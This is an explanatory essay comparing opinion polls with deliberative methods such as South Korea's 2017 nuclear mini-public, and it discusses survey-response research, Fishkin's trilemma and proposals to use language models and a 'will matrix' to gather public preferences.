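# Deliberation and AI tools for finding out what people want, compared with polling

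## Polls, deliberation and the problem of scale

Opinion polling and public deliberation are two ways of finding out what a population wants. Pollsters put fixed questions to a sample of people, who usually answer alone and immediately. In a deliberation, participants receive information, hear each other's arguments and have time to think before they are asked for their views. Researchers now also use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly programs that read and write text, to help inform the participants and sum up what they say.

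In 2017 South Korea used both polling and deliberation to consider whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had promised to move the country away from nuclear power, and his government had halted work on them. A state commission, which had to recommend whether construction should resume, began with phone interviews of 20,006 people, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*. It then invited 500 randomly selected citizens to deliberate. They received briefing materials from pro- and anti-nuclear organisations and heard lectures by competing experts, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017). In the end 471 people took part, spending three days together in October. In their final vote, 59.5 percent favoured finishing the reactors and 40.5 percent favoured abandoning them,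 as Jung (2017) reported in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*.

In the phone survey, participants had a few minutes to answer and relied on what they remembered from the news. By the last questionnaire in October, they had spent weeks on the subject, read the case for each side, and listened to people who cared most about a stable power supply and others who cared most about safety. They knew more about the alternatives, including what it would mean to write off a project on which the country had reportedly spent $1.4 billion, according to Power Magazine. They also knew their answers could influence the decision, because Moon had promised to respect the commission's recommendation, as Aju Daily reported.

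Many participants came to a view only during the process. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) found that about 130 were undecided before the three-day meeting and about 13 after it. Most of the undecided ended up in favour of resuming construction, according to *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea* (Isozaki, 2018). Yet Power Magazine reports that 53.2 percent of the same panel wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future, and only 9.7 percent wanted it to rely more. Isozaki adds that Japanese media reported the vote as a public rejection of the government's plan to give up nuclear power. That mistake is easy to make from the answer to the yes-or-no question alone.

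The woman on the phone already had a *preference*, which is a person's ranking of options or outcomes, whether or not they have thought it through. A pollster combines thousands of answers like hers into a *survey signal*, a summary of what a population wants, based on individual answers to survey questions. She had little *context*, which is what a person needs to answer well: the facts, the alternatives and their drawbacks, other people's reasons, and how the answer will be used. *Deliberation* means weighing options and reasons before deciding, and it is collective when a group does it by discussion. A *considered judgement* is the view a person holds after receiving context and weighing it. The 471 participants formed a *mini-public*, a group chosen by lottery to resemble the population and asked to deliberate on its behalf. Their 59.5 percent is also a survey signal, because it was calculated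 from questionnaires, but it summarises considered judgements rather than answers given with little context.

Context can also influence people's views. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, studied the replies to open questions in the final survey about what the government should do next. Local residents, companies and land came up 189 times, behind only nuclear power and renewables, although Kim and Yim found just one mention of them in the lectures and briefing materials, lasting about five seconds. Campaigners against the reactors had spoken at length about the suffering of local residents in a presentation just before the survey, and Kim and Yim conclude that participants gave too much weight to what they had heard last. The evidence is circumstantial. It comes from one event with no comparison group, and the vote went against the campaigners. Still, it is a reason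 to ask who supplies the context and in what order. Deliberation also doesn't always increase support for nuclear power. Matsui (2020) compares the Korean case with a 2012 Japanese deliberation, after which support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly.

### Gallup and the sampling poll

Before modern polling, politicians had few ways of learning what the public thought between elections. James Bryce, a British writer on American politics, considered this the obvious weakness of government by public opinion. In a passage quoted in the American Historical Association's *Are Opinion Polls Useful?* (1946), he wrote that an election can at most show how people divide between two or three large parties. Newspapers tried to measure public opinion with straw polls, counting the postcards that readers chose to send back.

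George Gallup, a journalism teacher from Iowa turned market researcher, replaced the postcards with a sample built to resemble the population. Hawbaker (1993), in *Taking 'the pulse of democracy'*, traces the method to his doctoral research on newspaper readers. Gallup and his helpers went through a newspaper column by column with each of a thousand readers, men and women from town and country and from five economic classes. Nobody had read more than half of it, including those who had first claimed to have read every word. In September 1935 his American Institute of Public Opinion asked people across the United States whether the government was spending too little, too much or about the right amount on relief and recovery. Sixty percent said it was too much, and about forty newspapers printed the result.

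The next year's presidential election established the method's reputation. The *Literary Digest*, a magazine, collected about 2.3 million replies and forecast that Franklin Roosevelt would lose. Gallup used a far smaller sample and correctly forecast that he would win. The magazine had written to people who were richer than average, and Roosevelt's opponents were keener to reply, so collecting more replies the same way would not have corrected the error.

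If a share *p* of the population holds some view, a random sample of *n* people will estimate that share to within about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) in 95 cases out of 100. For an evenly split public and a sample of 1,000, the margin is about 3 percentage points. The formula does not include the size of the population, so a sample of 1,000 is about as precise for a continent as for a city, as long as it is a small part of the whole population.

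Gallup hoped polling would make politics more democratic. "We've opened up the process," he said later, contrasting polls with the smoke-filled rooms where politicians used to settle matters. He conceded there was "no social value in predicting elections", as The Nation recounts, and hoped the statistical methods would prove more useful elsewhere in public life.

### Deliberative democracy

A good sample determines whose answers a poll counts, but it has no effect on how those people arrived at their answers. This concerns the theorists of deliberative democracy, a school of political thought that took shape in the 1980s and 1990s. They hold that a decision is legitimate only if people have exchanged reasons first, and that adding up votes or poll answers, however accurately, is not enough.

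The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas laid much of the groundwork with his account of how people reach understanding by giving each other reasons, in a discussion open to anyone with something relevant to contribute. The American philosopher Joshua Cohen described an ideal procedure in which participants are equals, can propose anything, and must give reasons for what they propose. They aim for a consensus based on those reasons and take a majority vote if they cannot reach one. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson added that the reasons must be ones that other citizens can understand and accept, and that a decision binds everyone for now but stays open to challenge.

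The Stanford political scientist James Fishkin turned the theory into a procedure, the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample before and after balanced briefing and moderated discussion. In *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (2019), he cites Athens as a precedent. After the Peloponnesian War, the Athenians no longer let their mass Assembly make laws alone. A decree became law only if a majority of a body of citizens chosen by lot approved it after hearing the arguments on both sides for a day. Fishkin argues that a modern state with millions of citizens can use the same device, because a sample's precision depends on its own size rather than the population's.

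He claims that the result shows what the population would conclude if it could consider the issue in depth under good conditions. That measurement can fail if the sample is unrepresentative or the conditions are bad. Even an accurate measurement does not guarantee legitimacy, which is the subject of the philosophers' claim, because a deliberative poll might estimate the public's considered judgement very well while leaving nearly all of the public out of the exchange of reasons.

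### Fishkin's trilemma

Fishkin generalizes this difficulty by naming three things that a democracy should want. These are political equality, which means that everyone's view counts the same, mass participation, which means that most of the population takes part, and deliberation. In *Deliberative Democracy*, he defines deliberation as people forming their views on good information, good-faith discussion and a balanced account of the competing arguments. Familiar institutions that secure two of these goals tend to lose the other. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) sort the usual methods on this basis in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

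A referendum lets everyone vote and counts each vote equally, but it gives up deliberation. A single vote among millions almost never changes the outcome, so a voter has little reason to study the details of, say, pension finance. The economist Anthony Downs called this rational ignorance. Campaigners can exploit it because they can persuade inattentive voters without a sound argument.

An open online forum lacks political equality. Anyone can join and people may argue seriously, but those who take part are the people with spare time, good internet access or an organisation behind them. Their views may differ a good deal from those of people who stay away, and having more participants does not correct this, as the *Literary Digest* found.

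A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several days and writes recommendations. The lottery gives everyone a similar chance of a seat and the format allows real discussion, but the assembly gives up mass participation. The Korean panel, which had the same limit, included roughly one in every 100,000 South Koreans. Everyone else had to decide whether to accept a conclusion reached through discussions they had not heard. Political equality can also suffer, because people who win the lottery may decline, and Tessler and colleagues warn that groups with more time and resources can end up over-represented.

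An ordinary opinion poll does worse than any of these by Fishkin's standards. At best it meets only one of the three, political equality, which it achieves through its sample. But it is cheap and quick, which matters to a government that needs an answer by next month.

The trilemma is a generalisation about existing institutions, and nobody has proved that the three goals are incompatible. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed achieving all three through a national holiday, Deliberation Day, on which citizens would be paid to spend the day discussing public issues in local gatherings. The obstacle is scale. Fifty million voters in groups of twelve would make more than four million groups, each of which would need a moderator and a way to pass its questions and conclusions on to everyone else.

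### Why language models matter here

Much of that cost comes from handling words. A pollster can question a large sample cheaply because respondents choose from a list, and a computer can count their choices. Reasons come as speech or free text, which until recently only people could read with any understanding. Landemore (2023), in *Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI*, gives the example of France's Great National Debate of 2019, which drew 1.5 million participants. She argues that in consultations of this kind, politicians were overwhelmed by the raw material and ignored much of what citizens had contributed. If each participant had written only 100 words, one official reading 250 words a minute would have needed 10,000 hours, or about five working years, to read it all once.

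A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. It writes an answer by repeatedly predicting a likely continuation and adding it to the text. Developers train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions. The same program can then summarise a thousand comments, translate them, answer a participant's question or draft a statement for a group to vote on, without new software for each job. The amount of text a model can process at one time, called its context window, used to be a severe limit. In 2021, researchers summarised books with a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that could process only about 1,500 words at once. Tessler and colleagues report that the largest context windows grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025.

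AI tools that read and write large amounts of text could ease the trilemma in several ways. Voters could question a well-informed assistant before a referendum. Officials could get a usable summary of what people wrote in an open forum, though the summary would not make those people representative. Small-group discussion could reach more than the few hundred people human moderators can serve, which is the possibility that most interests Landemore. Tessler and colleagues base their own argument on the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements of common ground. Its developers tested it in groups of up to five people.

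They acknowledge that much could go wrong in scaling from five people to a million. A model that drafts statements for a very large group, with approval as the only goal, may produce short, bland ones that nobody objects to. With 1,000 opinions going in, a human reader can no longer easily tell whether the model has invented some of the views it reports. The model may also misinterpret some people more often than others, such as those who write in non-standard English.

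Even with better models, summarising a million comments would tell the organisers what people wrote without the commenters hearing each other. This brings the organisers closer to mass participation, but deliberation, as Cohen or Fishkin uses the word, also requires each participant to meet opposing reasons and spend time weighing them. A program can make those reasons easier to find and understand, but it cannot make one vote among fifty million more likely to decide the outcome, so voters still have a fairly good reason not to make the effort.

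## What an answer to a poll question records

When pollsters add up answers, they assume each one reports a view the person already held. That is reasonable when they ask which party someone voted for, but many people asked about policy have to work out an answer while the interviewer waits.

The psychologists Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski divide answering a poll question into four steps, according to Zaller and Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). The person decides what the question is about, searches her memory for relevant thoughts, combines them into a judgement, and picks the option that best fits it.

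One question in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, is whether the government should save money by cutting services, including schools and health care. One person thinks of schools when she hears "services", and another thinks of welfare payments. She may then think of a nephew's crowded classroom, last month's tax bill, or both, in which case she has to weigh them against each other. Then she must turn a mild reluctance to cut into a number on a seven-point scale. The scale has no number for someone who would spend more on schools and less on everything else. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, say that ordinary polling produces instinctive opinions on constrained options.

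Wanting to look good can also affect the last step. In *Nonattitudes*, Smith (1981) reports that checks against official records show that people overreport voting and owning a library card, and underreport bankruptcy and drunken driving. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that some people likewise offer an opinion because having one looks better than having none.

### Non-attitudes

The American political scientist Philip Converse published the best-known evidence of this in 1964. Interviewers for a national election study had asked the same people the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side two years later, and ten in twenty would have done so if everyone had tossed a coin. Smith reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 between one round and the next. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the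 same order on the scale, and 0 would mean that the first answer was no guide to the second.

Converse rejected the explanation that people had changed their minds, because the totals hardly moved, so changes in one direction would have had to cancel changes in the other almost perfectly. The answers from 1956 also predicted those from 1960 about as well as they predicted those from 1958. If people had gradually changed their minds, the link should have been weaker over the longer gap.

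Converse proposed instead that the public consists of people with a real opinion, who never change it, and people with none, who answer at random. If this "black-and-white" model was right, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must have been guessing, so the switchers' 1958 answers should be unrelated to their 1960 answers. This prediction held almost exactly for a question on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The fit was looser on the other questions, and Converse allowed for a small number of people who had really changed their minds. Answers with no opinion behind them became known as *non-attitudes*. Smith reports that, in the extreme case, up to 80 percent of the public seemed to be giving them.

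George Bishop and colleagues looked for non-attitudes more directly, by asking people in the Cincinnati area about a Public Affairs Act that did not exist. According to Smith, a third of them took a side. When Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but very obscure bills, 26 to 31 percent offered opinions. One of the bills, the Monetary Control Act, dealt with bank regulation, but many respondents apparently inferred from its name that it would curb inflation and supported it for that reason. Those answers weren't random, and the same people would probably have given them again a year later. This counts against Converse's picture of respondents who answer as if tossing a coin, but it also means that people can give a consistent answer based on a misunderstanding.

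Most people in these experiments did admit that they had no opinion, and more people do so when the question makes it easy. In 1978 the General Social Survey, another American academic survey, asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. The share who answered "don't know" was 4.7 percent when interviewers did not mention that option and 22.4 percent when they did. A pollster using the first version would have reported a political position for roughly 18 percent of the sample who would have declined to state one if offered the option.

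People who answer "don't know" may still have thoughts on the question. Smith found that between a third and a half of the people who took no side in the 1956 and 1960 surveys were torn between the two sides. Other people give opinions without knowing the relevant facts. In a Gallup poll that Smith cites, 96 percent had an opinion on how important a balanced budget was, but a quarter did not know whether the budget was balanced at the time and only 3 percent knew the approximate size of the deficit. Such opinions are not always worthless. For example, a person who objects to minimum wages on principle can sensibly oppose an increase without knowing the current rate.

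### Answers as samples of considerations

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman, also political scientists, agreed with Converse that most people have no fixed position for a poll to record, but they thought the usual reason was inner conflict rather than indifference. In their model, a person holds many *considerations*, or reasons for favouring one side of an issue or the other, and on most issues some favour each side. When asked a question, she averages the considerations that come to mind. Chance partly determines which ones these are, and she is somewhat more likely to recall those she has thought about recently.

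In May 1987, one survey respondent, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending because the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted spending cut because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. Converse would have had to count this as a non-attitude, but the teacher had two strong opinions, and the interviewer recorded only one of them each time.

The teacher took part in a study that collected considerations along with answers. Interviewers asked 457 people in May, and 360 of them again in June, about job guarantees, aid to Black Americans and government services. Some respondents, chosen at random, answered each question and then told the interviewer what had gone through their minds. The rest had to talk about both sides before answering. Zaller and Feldman found signs of conflict in 36 to 48 percent of the first group, depending on the issue,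 and in roughly three quarters of the second. The considerations correlated with the answers at about 0.7 in the first group and 0.4 in the second. The higher figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since a person who has just chosen an option may well remember the reasons that justify it. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the gap to errors in coding the answers, and concede that the correlations do not prove that the considerations caused the answers.

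The order of the questions can change a poll's result. Suppose a woman has ten considerations about whether the government should provide more services. Six are in favour, and the four against are all about taxes. If she answers on the first one that comes to mind, and each is equally likely, her probability of saying yes is 6/10. If the interviewer has just asked about her income tax, and this makes each tax consideration twice as likely to come to mind as each of the others, the probability falls to 6/(6 + 4 × 2) = 6/14, or about 43 percent. Among 1,000 people like her, about 600 would say yes without the tax question first and about 430 would say yes with it, even though nobody has learned anything new or changed their mind.

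Drawing on more considerations would not protect the respondent from the effect of the tax question. If she makes three independent draws and answers with the majority, her chance of saying yes is 65 percent without the tax question and 39 percent with it, a wider gap than with a single draw.

An earlier question can greatly change how people answer the next one. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, interviewers asked half of a sample whether the United States should let communist reporters in, and 37 percent agreed. The other half were first asked whether Russia should let American reporters in, which most people favoured, and 73 percent then agreed to admit communist reporters. The first question probably made people think about fairness. It is hard to say which figure is the true one. Those who said yes after hearing both questions had considered something relevant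 that the others had probably overlooked, but they may also have felt trapped into being consistent.

### Constructed preferences

The woman in the example has a fixed set of ten considerations, so a patient interviewer could draw them all out and conclude that she leans towards more services by six to four. But research on gambling raised the possibility that two reasonable ways of asking can produce opposite rankings of the same person's preferences.

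The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the basic experiments in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. One bet might give a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, and the other a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Each is worth just under $4 on average. Many people chose the safer bet when asked which they would rather play, but many of the same people set a higher price on the riskier one when asked to price each bet separately. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people naming a price start from the sum they could win and adjust too little for the odds. The two psychologists later found the same reversals among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

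If someone ranks the safer bet first by one method and second by the other, neither method can be measuring a ranking she already had. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct their preferences when asked, using whatever the task makes prominent. Zaller and Feldman mention a similar theory by Timothy Wilson and Sara Hodges, that people make up their attitudes as they respond, from a large store of conflicting ideas.

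A survey about public spending could run into the same problem. It might ask which of two programmes people would rather fund, or how much extra tax they would pay for each, and the answers to the two questions could rank the programmes differently. The method matters more when the issue is less familiar and the options are closer. Lichtenstein and Slovic picked bets that were close in value, whereas people with a settled view on abortion will express it however the pollster asks. The method also matters in surveys that brief respondents first, because the briefing is part of the conditions under which people construct their answers.

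### The defence of polling

Most of the evidence against polls comes from polls themselves. Polling is cheap, so researchers can give two random halves of a sample different wordings and compare the answers, or question the same people again years later. Statisticians can also use the data to estimate what better-informed respondents would say. Researchers could not make such comparisons with the Korean deliberation on nuclear power.

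Random sampling keeps its advantage however people answer the questions. Real samples are never perfectly random, so pollsters give more weight to respondents from groups that are less likely to take part. The correction works as long as the people who answer resemble the people in their group who don't.

Pollsters can also deal with question order by keeping it the same from year to year or by having a computer shuffle it for each respondent. Zaller and Feldman dismiss these remedies as patches that make the problem less conspicuous. Their criticism is fair if the aim is to find out what share of the public "really" favours something. But a government may care more about a change in support than about its exact level, and if support rises by ten points while the wording and order stay the same, the questionnaire did not cause the rise.

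In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro defended collective public opinion using more than a thousand policy questions that American pollsters had repeated in identical words over about fifty years. Opinion on more than half of the questions had not changed significantly. They argued that where it had changed, the public was usually responding sensibly to events and new information.

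The total can stay about the same even when many individuals change their answers. If the woman with ten considerations is asked twice without the tax question, the probability that she gives the same answer both times is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent. But a thousand people like her will give about 600 yeses each time, because roughly as many switch from yes to no as from no to yes.

People's errors cancel only when they are independent. A tax question just beforehand, or a week of news about a scandal, pushes many people's answers in the same direction, and a bigger sample only measures the shifted result more precisely. Even when random answers cancel, they pull the total toward an even split. If 40 percent of the public hold firm views that split 75 to 25 in favour, and the other 60 percent answer at random, the poll will show 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 50 = 60 percent in favour. Repeating the poll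 next year will give 60 percent again, and each time the result will understate the majority among people who have a view.

A different defence holds that people's views are steadier than their answers suggest. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague questions, which a person can answer differently without changing their mind. In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder built on this argument by averaging each person's answers to many questions on the same subject. Suppose that views do not change, and that error and real differences between people contribute equally to the variance in answers. The correlation between two interviews is then 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 for a single question. Averaging four questions with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter, which raises the correlation to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

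The gain is smaller in practice. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, applied the method to 475 Americans who had answered four economic questions in 1972 and again in 1976. The average correlation between the two years' answers rose from 0.43 for one question to 0.61 for all four combined. The arithmetic above predicts about 0.75, so some people's views had shifted, or the four questions were not measuring quite the same thing, or the errors were not independent.

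Freeder and colleagues also point out that averaging a respondent's answers smooths out random day-to-day changes in opinion as well as the effects of bad wording, so a steadier average does not show that the questions were at fault. To separate the two explanations, they checked whether respondents knew which presidential candidate stood to the left of the other on each of the four issues. The correlation between respondents' 1972 and 1976 views was 0.88 among those who got all four right in both interviews and 0.36 among those who got none right. Both groups had answered the same questions, and the researchers had averaged their answers in the same way, so vague wording cannot easily explain the difference. Across this and several other American and British panels, Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20 to 40 percent of people hold stable views on many policy issues.

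That estimate is not settled. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, an analysis of panel surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, reports surprisingly stable preferences in many policy areas, including among less sophisticated respondents. Much of the disagreement is over what to count as error. The analysis uses a statistical model to estimate the preferences behind several answers. Freeder and colleagues avoided related error models because such models attribute noise from any source to the measurement, an objection that probably applies here too. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller accepted the main finding of Ansolabehere and colleagues, that correcting for error makes attitudes look substantially more stable and coherent. He denied that it refuted his own earlier account, and thought the field was still a long way from knowing exactly what people mean by their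 survey responses.

Stability is an imperfect test of a considered judgement. Freeder and colleagues leave open whether their well-informed respondents had stable views because they cared about the issues or because they had learned their party's line. Zaller cites research by Gabriel Lenz, one of Freeder's co-authors, which found that partisans readily adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when they vote. Polls can also miss strong feelings. In 1963 President Kennedy believed that voters would throw him out if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time did not show such a deep commitment, but Kennedy acted as if it existed, and Zaller thinks he may have been right.

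The averaging argument implies that pollsters should trust a scale built from many questions more than any single question. But newspaper reports of polls tend to put one question in the headline.

### Polls on AI policy

Public opinion on AI regulation is a good case for applying these points because the subject is new to most people and the policies are technical. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation. He also cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to handle AI safeguards. Rose, a former Meta employee who wants governments and companies to consult the public more, presents the two findings as evidence of a crisis of confidence.

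The first result is too lopsided for guessing to explain it. If 30 percent of the sample had answered at random, they would have added about 15 points to each side, and about 65 of the remaining 70 percent would still have had to call regulation urgent. So the poll is decent evidence that many people are uneasy and want the government to do something.

The poll result is much weaker evidence of support for any particular law. Rose lists jobs, mental health, misinformation and the environment among the public's worries about AI, and a respondent with any one of them in mind could call regulation urgent. Two people who gave the same answer might disagree completely about a bill on data centres. The result, as Rose reports it, also doesn't cover what people would give up for regulation. People who want regulation in general might feel differently about a rule that delayed a medical tool or made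 a service they use more expensive, and a question that mentioned the delay would bring other considerations to mind. As the Monetary Control Act example illustrates, people readily support a measure whose name suggests that it will deal with something they worry about.

The question about trust measures something else, and its result does not contradict the first, because a person can want the government to act quickly and doubt that it will act well. Democrats and independents trusted the federal government significantly less than others did, and Rose suggests that the likely reason was Republican control of Washington. If he is right, the survey partly recorded opinion about the party in power, which could change after an election even if nobody's views on AI did. Respondents who preferred experts to politicians and companies also did not necessarily want experts to make the rules. The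 comparison does not settle who would appoint the experts or what should happen when they disagree.

A legislator with both results would know that most voters want action and that many would be suspicious of whoever took it. To find out whether voters would accept a particular policy, such as a licensing scheme for the largest models, she would need a question that described the scheme and its drawbacks, and many respondents would be thinking about it for the first time.

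## The argument that a survey signal needs context and deliberation

A legislator can use a questionnaire to find out what voters think of a licensing scheme for AI models. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more ambitious "will of humanity" signal, a permanent public record of what people everywhere want for the future, which governments, companies and AI systems could consult before acting. Co-author Aviv Ovadya supports the project but warns in the appendix that people might treat such a signal as sufficient by itself.

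### The will matrix

Konya and colleagues start from the belief that humanity should choose its own future. They take their idea of will from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who described it as the last appetite or aversion before a person acts. They define a person's will as the preferences about the future that the person has reached by deliberating and holds strongly enough to act on, which excludes whatever someone lingers over while idly scrolling through a social network.

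Konya and colleagues propose to store this will in a "will matrix", their version of an *opinion matrix*, which has a row for each person, a column for each statement, and that person's support for the statement in each cell. The statements can be anything that describes a possible future, from a sentence about global temperature to a virtual-reality tour of a redesigned city. To score how well a possible future suits someone, a computer multiplies the person's support for each statement by how well that future fits the statement, then adds up the results. In symbols, the score of future *k* for person *i* is Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼmⱼₖ*, where *wᵢⱼ* is the person's support for statement *j* and *mⱼₖ* is the fit between the statement and the future. This gives a separate score for each person, and they take no firm position on how to combine the scores of people who disagree.

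They also sort wants into kinds. A want is well-informed if it would stay the same once the person understood reality perfectly, and misinformed if it would change. A man who opposes a tax law because he thinks it would raise his taxes, when it would lower them, has a misinformed want. A want is terminal if the person wants the thing for itself, and instrumental if she wants it as a means to something else. In their example, a person wants there to be no nuclear reactors because she believes they cause cancer. Her terminal want is for people not to die slow and painful deaths. Instrumental wants are more likely to be misinformed because they depend on beliefs about cause and effect.

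Suppose this person fully supports (a score of 1) both the statement that reactors should not exist and the statement that people should not die painful deaths. Suppose also that closing the reactors would mean burning more coal, whose smoke would kill more people than the reactors do. A future without reactors scores 1.2, because it fits the statement about reactors perfectly (1) and the one about deaths badly (say 0.2). A future with reactors scores 0.8, because it does not fit the statement about reactors at all (0) but fits the one about deaths fairly well (0.8). A government that followed the matrix would close the reactors and cause more of the deaths she wanted to prevent. If it counted only her terminal want, it would keep them running, because that future fits the statement about deaths better (0.8 against 0.2).

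Konya and colleagues concede in a footnote that the table cannot show which wants serve which others. They recommend giving priority to wants that are terminal and well-informed, which would deal with this case. But nearly everyone agrees that people should not die painfully, so wants of that kind rarely settle a political dispute. Someone still has to predict how many deaths each policy would cause, and whoever does that more or less makes the decision. Asking the public about reactors at least leaves that judgement to them, though they may get it wrong.

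Nobody could collect every person's vote on every statement. Konya and colleagues imagine that each human contributes one statement and then spends a year without sleep voting on other people's statements, one every ten seconds. Each person would cast about 3.15 million votes, covering about 0.04 percent of the 8 billion statements, which matches the published estimate. Voting on all of them would take about 2,500 years, or more than 30 lifetimes. At ten minutes a day, it would take around 365,000 years. A larger population doesn't help, because each new voter also adds a statement for everyone else to vote on.

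### How the signal would be gathered

As a first approximation, Konya and colleagues would use a platform such as Polis or Remesh, where participants write short statements and vote on each other's. (Konya works for Remesh.) A language model would draft a huge number of questions, predict the replies to each, and keep the questions whose replies overlapped least. Participants would vote on a varied selection of statements, and software would predict their votes on the rest. Voting would run continuously instead of in occasional rounds. Local teams would recruit a representative sample in every country, including people without internet access, and outsiders could check the sample against approximate location data. An international organisation would publish the results for free, and an endowment would fund it so that no funder could pressure it.

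Konya and colleagues would count a click as evidence of will only if it is a deliberate and voluntary act whose effect on the future both sides understand. If a person knows that one button makes a statement more likely to come true, another makes it less likely and a third does nothing, their choice shows what they want to happen. Elections meet this condition because a constitution sets out what follows from the votes. Many opinion polls do not, because respondents do not know how the results will be used.

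An appendix contains a proof that votes on such a platform can meet the condition. In the proof, an AI system chooses between two actions, each of which would make one of two statements true, by adding up people's support for each statement. A vote for a statement raises its total, which makes the matching action more likely to be chosen. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is weak, because one vote among billions would change the total by almost nothing. Voters would have the same excuse for not studying the question that they have in a referendum. The predicted votes, which would fill nearly the entire table, do not meet the condition, because nobody has acted.

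The plan also gives participants little context. They must have "sufficient time" to consider a statement before voting, but the outline includes no balanced briefing, no experts to question and no discussion beyond reading what others have written. Elsewhere, Konya and colleagues recommend that governments use citizens' assemblies when the public knows too little about an issue, but they consider a platform of this kind the best available tool for AI systems. They imagine an AI with two "heads", one constantly asking people what they want and the other acting on the answers. The votes would then guide a vast number of decisions with no assembly in between.

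Ovadya, who works at the AI & Democracy Foundation, objects mainly to the proposal's framing. He agrees that an open public signal would be a valuable input to collective decisions. But he fears that the phrase "will of humanity" suggests a single being with coherent goals, and that calling it a signal suggests it is sufficient even if "primarily elicited via poll". People who build such systems could then lose sight of the purpose, which he describes as understanding what people truly want given sufficient context. He has good grounds for concern, because the plan for gathering the signal has the scale and fairly careful sampling of a very good poll, but the part that would make it deliberative is the least detailed.

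His worry implies roughly the following argument. On many questions, people have no formed view for a survey to record. What they want as a means to an end depends on their factual beliefs. Organisers can give them the missing context without steering them towards an answer. When a group has to choose for everyone, its members need to exchange reasons, and adding up their separate answers is no substitute. If these claims hold, a survey signal can inform a collective decision but cannot justify it.

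### Unformed views and mistaken beliefs

The evidence on unstable answers supports the claim that many views are unformed, at least on technical and unfamiliar subjects such as AI policy. It does not show that every survey needs a briefing, since on some subjects most people's opinions are settled.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each value she thinks relevant, then weighs those evaluations against each other where she can, and finally decides. A voter considering a licence for large AI models might judge it good for safety, bad for prices and unfair to small companies, then decide that safety matters most and support the licence. A yes-or-no question records only her conclusion, so a government can't tell from her answer how she would react if the facts or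 the scheme changed. If prices turn out to rise only a tenth as much as she feared, her support may strengthen, and if the scheme exempts small companies, one of her objections disappears.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that if people construct their preferences partly through interaction, a system that follows a snapshot of those preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. A single briefing followed by a single vote also produces a snapshot, although a better-informed one.

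Context does not always help people form a view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may know everything relevant and still be unable to say that one option is better, or that they are equally good. If a questionnaire requires an answer, whether before or after deliberation, the organisers will report a ranking that she does not have. Pollsters can easily avoid this by adding an option to say that the choice is too hard.

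The claim about means and facts is almost true by definition for the woman who opposes reactors only because she thinks they cause cancer, but real opponents of nuclear power often have several reasons. They may worry about accidents, dislike leaving waste to their grandchildren or distrust the company that runs the plant. Some may believe the cancer story because they already dislike reactors, and correcting it would not change their minds. So a false belief behind an answer doesn't prove that the answer would change without it, and the only way to find out is to correct the belief and ask again.

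Konya and colleagues propose using deliberative polls to estimate how misinformed the public was, based on how much answers change between the first and last questionnaires. This measure is rough because people may change their views after learning a fact, but also because another participant's story touched them or the last speaker was persuasive. They may also keep their views because experts on both sides made the same mistake. Organisers should therefore ask factual questions as well, and check whether the people who corrected their answers are the ones who changed their views.

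### Who chooses the context

Someone has to decide which facts go into a briefing, which experts speak, and for how long. A government that wants a particular answer could make those choices to produce it, then announce that an informed public agrees. The Korean participants who wrote so much about compensation for local residents may have been responding to one late presentation. The risk grows with the importance of the result. Konya and colleagues list the deliberate corruption of human will as an open problem, because a signal that steered powerful institutions would give companies and governments a strong incentive to manipulate what people want.

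Defenders of deliberation can reply that polls steer people too, because a pollster chooses the topic, the wording and the options. Revel and Pénigaud cite sociologists who argue that pollsters help shape opinion by deciding which issues to survey. They see some promise in letting people answer open questions in their own words, because the answers can reveal that a problem is usually framed in a distorted way. This reply shows that no method is neutral, but not that all methods steer equally. Three days of organised lectures offer far more opportunity to steer people than a twenty-word question does.

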